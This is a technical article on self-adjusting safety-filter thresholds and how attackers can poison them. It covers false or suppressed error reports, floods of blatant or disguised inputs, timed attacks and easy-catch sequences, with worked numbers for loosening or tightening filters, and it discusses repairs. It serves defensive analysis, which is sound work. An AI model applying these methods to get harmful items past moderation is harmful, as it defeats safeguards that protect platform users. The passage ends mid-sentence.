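# Safety thresholds that adjust themselves under attack: convergence, bounded drift and failure modes

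## How a safety threshold adjusts itself and how an attacker can reach it

A safety threshold is the cut-off at which an automatic filter blocks an input. Such filters screen news site comments, email, network traffic and chatbot prompts. A classifier gives each input a score (s) from 0 to 1, where higher means more suspicious, and the filter blocks the input if its score is at least the threshold (τ). In the simplest systems, a person sets τ once, but other systems adjust it as traffic and error reports come in. An error report is any information, true or false, about whether a past decision was a mistake. Adjusting τ can help the filter keep up with changing traffic, but the adjustments depend on data from strangers, some of whom may want to shift the threshold for their own purposes.

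### Scores, misses and false alarms

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored the toxicity of online text since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak at 500 million requests a day. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Discourse, a program for running forums, has a plug-in that compares these scores with thresholds that each site sets. If a post's score is above a threshold, Discourse asks the writer whether they really want to post it.

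Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments a day, 100 of them toxic, and blocks any that a classifier scores at or above a threshold of τ = 0.8. If the filter blocks 80 of the toxic comments, the other 20 appear on the site, so the miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that pass, is 20%. If it also blocks 9 of the 900 harmless comments, perhaps because friends are swearing at each other, the false-alarm rate (φ), the share of harmless inputs blocked, is 1%. Raising τ to 0.9 loosens the filter and might let 35 toxic comments through while blocking only 3 harmless ones. Lowering τ to 0.6 tightens the filter and might reduce misses to 8 but increase false alarms to 45, or 5%. As long as the classifier stays the same, either change reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

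A Perspective score of 0.8 has no natural interpretation. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the score does not correspond to how common or severe toxicity is, or to how far annotators agree, and Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, which few forums resemble. We can therefore judge a threshold only by its errors, and one of the two kinds, the miss, is hard to see. People whose harmless posts are removed tend to complain, and large platforms count such mistakes, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains. That count differs from φ because it rises whenever the company acts on more content, even if the precision of its decisions stays the same. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) note in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm a classifier misses appears as passed traffic, so the block rate does not reflect it.

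### Why operators move the threshold

A cut-off that worked last year can fail because the traffic has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, lists slow changes in language, mixtures of languages and new attacks among the causes. Leong also stresses that a classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until somebody supplies correct labels, which may take days or weeks in production.

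The classifier can also change while the threshold stays fixed. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service, says that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time". Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a list of changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard collection of test prompts with a later version of Perspective. Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. One prompt's score rose from 0.11 to 0.89.

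There is also a mathematical argument for moving the threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single threshold is best for every dataset, model and method of adaptation, and that the best moving threshold does at least as well as the best fixed one. The paper's thresholds don't block content but trigger drift alarms, which tell a system that its data have changed and it should retrain. The second result still applies to thresholds that block content, because a fixed threshold is just a moving threshold that stays constant, so the best moving threshold cannot be worse. For the same reason, the result proves less than the paper's phrase "strictly superior" suggests. It concerns the best sequence of thresholds anyone could have picked and does not guarantee that a particular update rule will find it, especially when an attacker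 supplies some of the data.

The experiments in the same paper support this. On airline data, the proposed algorithm cut one detector's alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.64% to 58.31%. With a different detector on the same data, the algorithm lowered accuracy from 55.62% to 52.17% when the classifier retrained only after an alarm. Gains were much more common than losses across all the experiments.

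A more persuasive case comes from finance. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) predicted the volatility of share prices with ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Their comparison method recomputed its cut-off from the last 1,250 trading days, yet it failed badly on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Once they added a small correction after each error, the hit rate stayed near 90%. They chose to display four of the twelve stocks because the comparison method had clearly failed on them, but the corrected method did well on all twelve. Nobody in the experiment was trying to push the cut-off.

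### Four ways of updating

Correction after error reports moves the threshold τ a little each time someone learns whether a decision was right. Online conformal prediction, which includes the method of Gibbs and Candès, adjusts a threshold this way so that the long-run error rate meets a target. In a safety filter, a miss lowers τ and a caught harmful input raises it by a smaller amount. The target rate (α) is the long-run miss rate at which the two balance, and the step size (η) is how strongly one report moves τ.

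A filter can also block a fixed share of recent traffic. For example, it can sort the scores of the last 10,000 inputs and set τ just low enough to block the top 1%. Nobody has to judge whether any decision was right. The filter blocks about 1% of inputs whether ten or a thousand harmful ones arrive that day.

Detectors of network intrusions and faulty machinery more often compute the cut-off τ from a learned baseline, which consists of stored recent inputs or statistics that describe normal traffic. For example, τ might be three standard deviations above the average score, so it moves as new inputs enter the baseline and change the average. Leong instead compares live scores with a frozen reference, a baseline that live traffic never updates. This prevents the movement but requires a period of calibration before the monitor can start.

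Staff also retune thresholds. After October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds of its classifier for violent content from Israel and Gaza, so that more content was removed automatically, according to a decision of its Oversight Board in the legal database CYRILLA. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced the opposite change, saying that filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

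### What an attacker controls

Poisoning means feeding a learning system inputs or reports meant to change its later decisions. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies poisoning as an attack on the training stage of machine learning and evasion as an attack on the deployment stage. This distinction does not hold for an adaptive threshold, which learns during deployment. An attacker can therefore poison it with just an account and without access to a training set.

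An attacker can most easily reach the threshold through the inputs, wherever they enter a baseline. If the software stores only the inputs that passed, the attacker has to stay under the current threshold while trying to move it. Storing every input removes that restriction.

Access to inputs and access to error reports are separate, and an attacker may have one without the other. In NIST's malware example, anyone can submit files to a shared database, but antivirus software decides the labels. On a social platform, a false complaint may have to fool a human reviewer before it affects the filter. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, review teams make the final call when the software has low confidence, and the software learns from each decision. Where user flags go straight into the update rule, no reviewer checks them first. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted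 Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) analyzes this case mathematically and bounds the threshold within a range that widens with the number of flipped reports.

The effect of the hostile share (ν), the fraction of traffic the attacker controls, depends on the update rule. For the filter that blocks the top 1% of the last 10,000 inputs, a hostile share of 1% is enough to loosen the threshold. The attacker sends 100 blatant inputs, all scoring 0.99, which use up the whole quota and let ordinary harmful inputs at 0.9 pass. To tighten the same filter, the attacker has to flood it with bland inputs that score near zero. Even when these make up half of all traffic, the filter blocks only 2% of everyone else's inputs, up from 1%.

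Finally, an attacker can choose when to act. During hours with little honest traffic, an attacker can supply a larger share of the total with the same effort. An attacker can also push the threshold slowly over weeks, so that the attack looks like an ordinary change in what people write, which the threshold is designed to follow.

An attacker wants either to loosen the threshold or to tighten it. Loosening lets harm pass, which is an integrity violation in NIST's terms. Tightening blocks so much harmless traffic that the service becomes unusable, an availability breakdown. Both have precedents in systems that retrain the whole classifier. In 2008 researchers poisoned spam filters with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filters began to block legitimate mail. Detectors that guard industrial plants often retrain on operating data because sensor readings change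 over the years, and an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make later attacks look normal.

In evasion, by contrast, the threshold does not change and the attacker disguises the input until its score falls below τ. NIST cites a study that found 100 deliberately disguised images among 4,600 that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. Most of the disguises were simple cropping, masking or blurring. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, made an early attempt to connect research on such attacks with research on changing data. They observed that most methods for handling change in data assume that it is benign and that an update can fix it, whereas an attacker first probes the deployed classifier and then produces changes aimed at that classifier. The attacks in their experiments are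 mainly evasion.

In practice the two can overlap. An attacker can tighten the filter even when every report is true. Suppose someone floods the forum with toxic comments disguised to score 0.3, and honest moderators report every miss. A rule with a target miss rate of 5% has to keep lowering τ until it catches them, and by then it also blocks many harmless comments.

### What "bounded drift" can mean

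Claims that an adaptive threshold has bounded drift, or stays stable under attack, can refer to any of four promises:

- The interval promise: τ never leaves a stated range.
- The closeness promise: τ stays near the value it would have had without the attack.
- The error-rate promise: the long-run error rate stays near its target.
- The recovery promise: τ returns to about its attack-free value within a stated time after the attack ends.

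Drift in the strict sense is the distance between the current threshold and the one the system would have reached without the attack. Only the closeness promise bounds that distance, and it requires stated limits on the attacker, such as a maximum hostile share.

The interval promise is the easiest to keep, but it can be nearly useless. In the forum example, suppose the filter now corrects τ after error reports, with a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01. Each reported miss lowers τ by 0.0095 and each reported catch raises it by 0.0005, so one miss cancels nineteen catches. τ has been staying near 0.5, and the software keeps it between 0 and 1. One night, when no honest reports arrive, an attacker files 53 false reports of misses, which is enough to lower τ to 0, where the filter blocks every comment. τ has stayed within its range the whole time, even though it has drifted by 0.5.

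Recovery from that night is slow because each reported catch raises τ by only 0.0005. The forum needs at least 1,000 catches, which takes ten days with 100 toxic comments a day and an honest report on every one. An attacker who wants to loosen this filter needs about 1,000 false reports of catches to raise τ from 0.5 to 1. It would take 53 true reports of misses to undo that, but each miss is a toxic comment on the site.

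Gibbs and Candès proved that their method keeps both the interval promise and the error-rate promise for any traffic, including traffic an attacker designs, as long as the reports are true. Their proof does not cover closeness or recovery. It also does not constrain φ in a filter that corrects only for misses, so the flood of disguised comments above could do its damage without breaking either promise.

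### A settled threshold and a settled error rate

Convergence means settling at a fixed value over time. The average error rate can converge even if the threshold that produces it does not. For example, if 100 harmful inputs arrive each day, and the filter catches all of them for nineteen days and none on the twentieth, the miss rate over the twenty days is 5%.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, showed that this gap exists even with no attacker, a fixed classifier and inputs drawn independently from one unchanging source. With a constant step size, the long-run error rate meets its target but the threshold never settles. In a safety filter, the threshold would infinitely many times reach a value that lets every harmful input pass, and infinitely many times reach one that catches them all. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate,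 the threshold converges to the single value that gives the target error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) has a similar pair of results for scores that change over time, with convergence if the scores themselves settle.

Something that happens "infinitely many times" can still be rare. To climb from 0.5 to 1 by chance, the forum's threshold would need at least 1,000 catches, plus nineteen more for every miss along the way. Catches also become rarer as τ rises, so the climb could easily take longer than the forum will exist. But an attacker does not have to wait for chance, and because the step size is constant, the threshold stays just as movable however long the forum has been running.

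Shrinking the steps reduces how far each false report moves the threshold, but it also slows recovery, whether from an attack or from a change in legitimate traffic. Gibbs and Candès describe the choice of step size as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the steps shrink while the traffic looks stable and return to a larger size when it seems to have shifted. Their error-rate guarantee still holds with these resets as long as they are rare enough and the steps never become too small. An attacker can also target the resets, because making the traffic look shifted brings back the large steps.

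## Proofs for thresholds corrected by true error reports

Gibbs and Candès call their correction rule adaptive conformal inference. A few lines of arithmetic prove that the rule meets its target rate when every report is true. The proof places almost no restrictions on the threshold.

They wrote it for prediction ranges, but in a safety filter the error that counts is a miss. Reviewers look at a harmful item and report whether the filter caught it. A catch raises τ by ηα, a miss lowers it by η(1−α), and harmless items don't change it. With a target rate of α = 0.01 and a step size of η = 0.05, a catch raises τ by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0495, so one miss cancels 99 catches. Later papers usually track a cut-off that rises after an error, which is the same rule with the scale reversed.

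### Two short proofs

Suppose the scores lie between 0 and B, and τ starts in that range. The first result is that τ never moves more than one step outside it. From inside the range, a single report can take τ at most ηα above B or η(1−α) below 0. If τ is above B, no score can reach it, so the filter misses the next harmful item and τ falls. If τ is below 0, every score reaches it, so the filter catches the next harmful item and τ rises. The argument assumes nothing about the inputs, but it requires true reports, because a false report of a miss can lower τ even when the filter is blocking everything.

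The second result comes from adding up the steps. Suppose reviewers have reported on T harmful items, of which the filter missed M. Each of the T − M catches raised τ by ηα and each of the M misses lowered it by η(1−α), so

final τ = initial τ + ηα(T − M) − η(1−α)M = initial τ + η(αT − M).

Rearranging gives

M − αT = (initial τ − final τ) / η.

The left side is the number of misses beyond the target. Since τ stays in a band of width B + η, the absolute value of the right side is at most (B + η)/η. Dividing by T shows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT).

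For B = 1 and η = 0.05, the filter can make at most 21 misses beyond αT, however many items arrive and whoever writes them. T counts only harmful items that somebody has reviewed. With a target of 1%, the filter can miss at most 31 of the first 1,000 such items. The bound guarantees a miss rate of 2% or less only after 2,100 of them, and 1.1% or less only after 21,000. Even if moderators reviewed every toxic comment, the forum with 100 a day would need 21 days to reach the 2% guarantee and 210 days to reach the 1.1% guarantee.

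The same subtraction works for any stretch of items, wherever it begins, so the filter can have at most 21 excess misses in any one day. But an attacker who has first pushed τ to the top of the range can cause nearly all 21 in a single day.

Gibbs and Candès argue that nobody can improve the bound much without knowing something about the starting point. In their example, there is one best threshold, and the miss rate changes linearly on either side of it. The excess misses add up, on average, to almost the distance between the initial and the best threshold, divided by η. Since the best threshold could be anywhere, a general bound has to allow for the whole range.

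Some ordinary engineering choices break these proofs. One is clipping τ to the range from 0 to 1, as the forum's software did. Suppose τ = 0 and a series of harmful items arrives, all disguised well enough to score 0. The filter catches the first, τ rises to 0.0005, and the filter misses the second. The original rule would now lower τ to −0.049, and the filter would catch the next 99 items. The clipped rule lowers τ only to 0, so the filter keeps catching one item and missing the next, for a miss rate of 50% instead of 1%.

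Late reports cause a different failure. Gibbs and Candès assume that the truth about each item arrives before the next item, and they list delayed and batched answers among the open problems. Suppose τ is 0.60 and no reports come in overnight. An attacker sends 100 items scoring 0.55, and all of them pass. In the morning, 100 true reports lower τ by 4.95, to −4.35, and the filter blocks everything until reviewers have reported 8,700 catches. The average eventually reaches its target, but only after τ has gone far outside its range and the forum has been unusable for months.

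### The same arithmetic in a wider setting

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, showed that this bookkeeping argument applies to much more than thresholds. The rule of Gibbs and Candès is a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a setting against the slope of a loss function. The loss function measures how bad the setting was on the latest item. Gradient equilibrium means that the average of these slopes tends to zero over time. For the loss that matches the filter, the slope is 1−α after a miss and −α after a catch, so the average slope tends to zero exactly when the miss rate tends to α.

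With a constant step size η, the average slope equals the initial setting minus the final one, divided by ηT. Equilibrium therefore holds exactly when the setting grows more slowly than T. A single number such as τ meets this condition if the slopes are bounded and always push it back beyond some distance, as they do here outside the score range. If an operator tunes several numbers jointly, a weak push may not keep them from spiraling outward. They can then grow like √T, and the average slope shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/T.

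The usual standard in online learning is low regret, which means that the total loss is hardly worse than that of the best fixed setting in hindsight. The paper proves that neither low regret nor equilibrium implies the other. To adapt its examples to a filter, suppose every harmful item scores exactly 0.7. A threshold that falls slowly towards 0.7 from above has almost no regret and converges to the right value, but it misses every item. A threshold that jumps between 0.2 and 1 in the right proportion hits the target miss rate exactly, but its loss is much larger than that of a threshold fixed at 0.7. A safety filter with a proof of low regret therefore still needs a separate proof about misses.

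### How easy catches loosen the filter

τ can move anywhere within the score range, and an attacker can steer it without any false reports. Suppose α = 0.01, η = 0.05 and τ = 0.50. The attacker sends 200 blatant items, and the filter catches them all. Honest reviewers report the catches, which raises τ to 0.60. The attacker then sends two items scoring 0.55, which the filter would have blocked at the start. The first passes and lowers τ to 0.5505. The second passes by 0.0005 and lowers τ to 0.501. The filter has missed 2 of 202 items, or 0.99%, which meets the 1% target, and the attacker can repeat the process.

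An attacker needs about 100 easy catches for every miss, but can accumulate the catches in advance. If 980 items scoring 0.99 raise τ from 0.50 to 0.99, nine items scoring 0.55 can then pass in a row before τ drops below 0.55. The overall miss rate is still under 1%, but the attacker has chosen which items pass and when. That may matter a lot if the nine items are instructions for something dangerous.

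Other people's harmful items make it harder for the attacker to keep the threshold high, because some of them pass at the higher threshold and these misses lower it again. But the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over everyone's items. If nine in ten reviewed harmful items are blatant ones from the attacker, nearly all the misses fall among the remaining tenth, and the miss rate there approaches 10% in the long run, even though the reported overall rate is still 1%.

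An average can be on target despite wide swings, as with the filter that catches everything for nineteen days and nothing on the twentieth. Gibbs and Candès saw milder swings with no attacker involved. In their experiments on share prices, the hit rate over two-year windows swung much further from its 90% target when they used the absolute forecasting error than when they measured the error relative to the predicted volatility. The rule and its long-run bound were the same in both cases, but the best cut-off moved around more with the absolute error.

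They do have a result about the miss rate at a given moment, under a model without an attacker. In that model the environment changes at random, without regard to τ, while the classifier stays fixed and the rule has run long enough for its starting point not to matter. Let D be the average distance that the best threshold moves from one item to the next, and L the steepest rate at which the miss rate changes with τ. Then the average squared gap between the current miss rate and α is at most

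L(1+η)D/η + Lη/2.

A larger step reduces the first term, which comes from lagging behind the changes, but increases the second, which comes from overreacting to single reports. The best step size is roughly η = √(2D). If L = 1 and the best threshold moves by 0.0002 per item, this gives η = 0.02 and a typical gap of up to 14 percentage points, which is hardly any assurance for a filter with a target of 1%. The model also doesn't cover an attacker who reacts to the threshold.

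### Shrinking the steps

In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos and colleagues let the steps get smaller over time. The limit on the gap between the average miss rate and α then becomes

(B + first step) / (latest step × T).

The bound divides by the latest step because a given movement of τ corresponds to more misses when each miss moves it less. In their experiments, the step for item t was 1/t^0.6, which is about 0.004 after 10,000 reviewed items. With B = 1, the bound then allows a gap of 5 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for a fixed step of 0.05. After a million items, the allowed gaps are 0.8 and 0.002 percentage points. Shrinking steps therefore give a much weaker guarantee against arbitrary inputs than a fixed step does.

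When the data are stable, τ converges to the best threshold. The proof requires that there be only one best threshold, that the step sizes have an infinite sum, and that their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets τ reach the best threshold from any starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the random part of its movement die out. If scores near the best threshold are common enough, the average squared distance from it shrinks at least as fast as the step size.

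However, the stable source can include a steady attacker. Suppose someone always supplies half of the reviewed harmful items, all of them blatant. Then τ converges to the value at which the filter misses 2% of everyone else's harmful items, twice the target rate.

The experiments had no attacker. On electricity demand in New South Wales and on a shuffled collection of photographs, the threshold fluctuated much more with a fixed step of 0.05 than with shrinking steps, but the error rate over the latest 1,000 items stayed closer to its target. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. After a few errors in a row, the fixed-step rule makes its next range so wide that it can hardly fail. An operator who watches only a rolling miss rate could therefore pick the less stable of two filters. Across more than 3,000 other time series, the fixed-step rule produced infinitely wide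 ranges, the counterpart of blocking everything, 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for shrinking steps.

If the traffic really changes after 10,000 items, the 1/t^0.6 schedule takes about 25 misses to lower τ by 0.1, while a fixed step of 0.05 would take three. If the change comes after a million items, the schedule takes about 400.

Because of this slowness, the easy-catches attack also takes more work but lets more items through. At 10,000 items, the attacker needs about 2,700 blatant items instead of 200 to raise τ from 0.50 to 0.60. Afterwards τ falls just as slowly, so fifteen items scoring 0.55 pass instead of two.

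Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested the version with resets. By default, it treats ten errors or thirty successes in a row as a change and resets the step to roughly the full width of the score range. This version had the fewest infinitely wide ranges, 0.5%, but its hit rate was 88.5% against a target of 90%. In a filter, anyone could trigger a reset by submitting thirty blatant items, since catching them would count as thirty successes. At the 10% target error rate of these experiments, five more catches would then raise τ by about 0.3. An operator would at least have to make resets much harder to trigger.

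### Smoothing the steps

Romano, Zaffran and Tibshirani (2026), in *Momentum Smooths the Path to Gradient Equilibrium*, kept the step size unchanged and averaged the corrections, a technique known as momentum. Each update uses, for example, 95% of the previous average and 5% of the newest correction. In a test on the volatility of BlackBerry shares from 1999 to 2025, momentum made the path much smoother while the long-run error stayed almost the same. Reducing the step size also smoothed the path but increased the long-run error.

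For a filter under attack this seems to me the wrong kind of smoothness.

Each report still moves τ by the same total amount, but the change is spread over later updates. In the easy-catches example, τ reaches 0.59 after 200 catches and has yet to rise slightly more because of them. The first misses then barely lower it, so six items scoring 0.55 pass instead of two. The delayed corrections then lower τ to about 0.33, even if the filter catches every later item, so harmless users suffer too. Smaller steps limit the damage. At this setting, the proof has to allow 19 extra steps for overshooting, which amounts to 0.95 when η = 0.05 but 0.095 when η = 0.005, the value Romano and colleagues used in their main illustration.

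### The price of long-run accuracy

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that the conflict between a tight long-run bound and a threshold that settles is partly unavoidable. The paper considers methods whose average miss rate stays within κT^(−β) of α at every T, on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. A higher β is stricter, and the fixed-step rule meets the strictest requirement, β = 1.

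The measure of accuracy on stable data is the number of items on which a method decides differently from an ideal filter, which knows the source and misses each new harmful item with probability exactly α. In the worst case over stable sources, the expected count for the best possible method grows like T^max(1/2, β). Learning the right threshold from data already causes about √T differences, so demands up to β = 1/2 do not raise the rate. Stricter demands raise it to T^β.

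This is because an ideal filter's number of misses varies by chance. With α = 0.01, it misses an average of 10,000 in a million harmful items, with a standard deviation of about 100. The fixed-step rule with η = 0.05 always stays within 21 misses of 10,000, which it can only do by repeatedly departing from the ideal decisions. Since β = 1, the number of departures grows in proportion to T, so a constant share of the filter's decisions on harmful items will differ from the ideal ones however long it runs, even on perfectly stable data.

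Shrinking steps avoid this but still make the count higher than necessary. If the step for item t is proportional to 1/t^(1−β), the count grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is above the achievable minimum of √T for every β strictly between 0 and 1. For the 1/t^0.6 schedule, β is 0.4 and the count grows like T^0.7. The count is higher because τ fluctuates around its best value by about the square root of the current step.

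Gui and colleagues reach the minimum with a different method. It computes the threshold from all past scores and overrides it only when the next decision could break the long-run limit. In simulations of 250,000 items, the overrides had almost no downside at β = 0.3.

One of those overrides would make no sense in a safety filter, because when the filter has caught too many harmful items, the method deliberately lets the next one through to bring the average back up. Gui and colleagues also analyze limits that are strict on only one side. A filter can cap its excess misses at a constant forever, with no lower limit on misses, and the count still grows only like √T. Few operators mind catching too many harmful items, so a one-sided limit removes much of the conflict.

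The count leaves out harmless items, though. Once the filter has used up its allowance of misses, it blocks all items, including harmless ones, until it has caught enough harmful items to restore the allowance. When α = 0.01, this takes 99 catches per miss. An attacker who can disguise items well enough to pass could exhaust the allowance and then keep the filter blocking everything almost permanently by disguising one in every hundred harmful items.

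### When reviewers see only some items

All these bounds concern the items that reviewers report on, which in most services are not a representative sample. Suppose there is no attack and every report is true, but reviewers find only one in ten of the harmful items that the filter misses, while confirming all those it blocks. When the rule holds the miss rate among reported items at 1%, the true miss rate is about 9%.

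Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, studied a related problem where only selected predictions matter. Suppose a classifier has a target error rate of 10% and people act on its output only when it narrows the answer to a single class. The errors then concentrate among those cases, so if half of all cases qualify, their error rate can reach 20%.

Their remedy is to update the threshold only on selected items and to shrink the steps as the number of selected items grows. The error rate among selected items then exceeds α by at most (B + first step)/(latest step × N), where N is the number selected. This bound doesn't depend on total traffic. With a fixed step of 0.05 and B = 1, a service that has selected 500 items can exceed α by up to 4.2 percentage points, whether those items came from ten million or from 600.

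A worse problem arises when the threshold determines which items people check. For example, reviewers might see only the items a filter blocks, because those are the ones users appeal. They can't report misses, so the operator aims instead for at most 10% of blocks to be mistakes. With η = 0.05, each wrongful block raises τ by 0.045 and each correct one lowers it by 0.005. An attacker submits harmless inputs that look dangerous, and reviewers truthfully report that the filter should have let them pass. If the classifier scores them high enough to be blocked each time, twelve such inputs take τ from 0.50 to above 1. The filter then blocks nothing, so reviewers have nothing to check and no report can bring τ back down.

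Humbert and colleagues describe this freezing as unavoidable for any method of this kind that has an error guarantee on every sequence and still produces useful output. Freezing was rare in their simulations, but those had no attacker. They suggest restarting the method with the data collected so far, and their convergence results carry over to the restarted method if the data are stable. The operator could also have reviewers check a random sample of all inputs, taking passed and blocked ones at the same rate. It could then return to a rule based on misses, which can't freeze as long as harmful items keep turning up in the sample.

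## Proofs for thresholds corrected by false error reports

The guarantee of Gibbs and Candès fails once some of the reports are false, and Wang and colleagues calculated by how much. In their model, each reviewed item produces one report, which is either true or the opposite of the truth. Their general results hold whatever the source or pattern of the false reports, so they cover both attackers and faulty data links. For scores between 0 and 1, their cut-off r equals 1 − τ, and the formulas below use τ.

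A safety filter can receive two kinds of false report. A false miss is a catch reported as a miss. The true report would have raised τ by ηα, but the false one lowers it by η(1−α), so τ ends up lower by η than it would have been. A false catch is a miss reported as a catch, and it leaves τ higher by η than the true report would have.

### How far the threshold can move

The limit of one step outside the score range holds only for true reports. If τ is already below 0, each false miss lowers it by another η(1−α), and there is no floor. Wang and colleagues prove that

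−η(1−α)(1 + false misses) ≤ τ ≤ 1 + ηα(1 + false catches).

Suppose the forum, with a target miss rate of 5%, a step size of 0.01 and τ = 0.5, runs without the software that keeps τ between 0 and 1. A thousand false reports of misses in a row lower τ to −9. Each true report of a catch then raises it by 0.0005, so at 100 toxic comments a day the forum blocks every comment for 180 days, and τ takes another ten days to return to 0.5. A thousand false reports of catches, starting from τ = 1, raise it only to 1.5, and 53 true reports of misses bring it back to 1.

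The effect on the miss rate follows from the same subtraction as before, with the false reports added. After T reviewed items,

misses − αT = (initial τ − final τ)/η + false catches − false misses.

Dividing by T and allowing for the worst position of τ gives the paper's first theorem. The average miss rate differs from α by at most the sum of three terms:

- (1+η)/(ηT), the limit that already holds for true reports
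- |false misses − false catches|/T, the imbalance between the two kinds
- max{α × false catches, (1−α) × false misses}/T, which allows for how far outside the score range τ may have ended up

A false miss and a false catch cancel in the equation, so the imbalance between them matters more than the total number of false reports. If 10,000 reports include 500 of each kind and τ ends where it began, the miss rate is exactly α. If all 1,000 are false catches instead, the miss rate is 10 percentage points above α. As long as τ stays near the score range, each 1% of reports that an attacker falsifies in one direction shifts the long-run miss rate by one percentage point.

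Balanced false reports can still do damage for a while if the attacker chooses their order. Suppose α = 0.1, η = 0.05 and τ = 0.50. Eighty harmful items scoring 0.40 pass, and the attacker gets each reported as a catch, which raises τ to 0.90. The filter then catches eighty items scoring 0.99, and the attacker gets each reported as a miss, which lowers τ to −2.70. The two kinds of false report are equal in number, but the filter has missed half of the 160 items. It then blocks everything until honest reviewers have reported 540 catches, by which time the overall miss rate has fallen to 11.4%.

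Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) had already studied online learning with malicious feedback in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*. They bounded regret by a quantity that grows with √T + k, where k measures the total amount of corruption. Low regret does not limit misses, so Wang and colleagues needed a separate proof.

### Where the miss rate settles

The equation also gives the long-run miss rate under a steady stream of false reports, as long as τ stays near the score range. The rule holds the *reported* miss rate at α, so the true rate must be the one that, combined with the false reports, produces a reported rate of α.

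Suppose each report is false with probability p, regardless of its content. If the true miss rate is m, the reported rate is m(1−p) + (1−m)p. Setting this equal to α gives

m = (α − p)/(1 − 2p).

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the true miss rate settles at 5.6%. Random errors tighten the filter because it catches far more items than it misses, so more catches than misses are misreported. Out of 1,000 items, the 944 catches produce about 47 false misses, while the 56 misses produce about 3 false catches. The paper's general limit for random flips allows a permanent gap of up to 2p, or 10 percentage points, which is rather loose here.

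Once p reaches α, the formula gives a miss rate of zero. If p exceeds α, the reported miss rate stays above the target even when the filter blocks everything, so τ keeps falling. For a target of 1%, even reports that are 99% accurate push the filter towards blocking everything. With a stricter target, fewer reporting errors are enough to do this.

An attacker who wants to loosen the filter would falsify only the misses. If a share h of them reach the software as catches, the reported rate is m(1−h), and the true miss rate settles at

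m = α/(1 − h).

Hiding half of the misses doubles the true miss rate, and hiding nine in ten multiplies it by ten. The operator's statistics show the target rate throughout. An attacker who only prevents the reports from being filed does almost as much damage. With α = 0.1, suppressing half of the misses this way gives a true miss rate of 18% instead of 20%.

An attacker needs about as many false reports to loosen the threshold as to tighten it. Suppose reviewers report on 10,000 harmful items and the target miss rate α is 1%. An attacker who hides 100 of 200 misses holds the true miss rate at 2%. Reporting 100 catches as misses instead holds the true rate at zero, which may require the system to block nearly everything.

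### Ignoring impossible reports

The simpler of Wang and colleagues' two proposed repairs checks each report against τ. If τ is at or below 0, the filter must have caught the item, so the software treats any report as a catch. If τ is above 1, it treats any report as a miss. Otherwise, it uses the report unchanged.

This puts τ back within one step of the score range and removes the third term of the theorem. On the forum, the first 53 of the thousand false misses still lower τ to just below 0. After that, the software accepts only about one in twenty, and τ never falls below −0.0095. The forum recovers in about ten days instead of 190. During the attack, τ is still so close to 0 that the filter blocks almost everything.

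Clipping τ to its range would break the guarantee. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) makes the general point that gradient descent need not reach equilibrium if each step is pulled back into a permitted region. Ignoring impossible reports instead keeps every step at full length and corrects only its direction.

The remaining limit on the miss-rate error is

(1+η)/(ηT) + |false misses − false catches|/T,

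where the second term now counts only false reports that arrive while τ is in range. Wang and colleagues concede that this isn't always smaller than the original limit, because the reports they discard may have balanced some that they keep. An attacker who steadily hides half of the misses may never push τ out of range at all. The check then never applies, and the miss rate still doubles.

### Probing with extreme thresholds

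The second repair is meant to estimate how the reports are corrupted. For occasional items, the software replaces the working threshold with 0 or 1. At 0 it catches every item, so a report of a miss must be false. At 1 it catches only items that score exactly 1, so a report that it caught any other item must be false. A share 1−α of these probes use 0 and the other α use 1, so their miss rate is close to the target. The working threshold does not change during a probe.

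For random flips, the software uses the probes to estimate the flip probability p and then reweights the ordinary reports. A reported miss counts as (1−p)/(1−2p) misses, and a reported catch counts as −p/(1−2p) misses. With p = 0.05, these are 1.056 and −0.056. If the estimate is right, a true miss counts as one on average and a true catch as zero, which removes the bias. The software still ignores impossible reports.

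Wang and colleagues also analyze false reports that come in stretches, such as those from a faulty sensor. They divide time into blocks of Δ reports and assume that at most f reports in a block differ from the first in whether they are true. The software probes the first item in each block to check its report, then assumes that the other reports are likewise true or false. If the first report was false, the software reverses the rest, which makes consistently false reports as useful as true ones.

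Some part of the error limit remains in almost every case, however long the filter runs:

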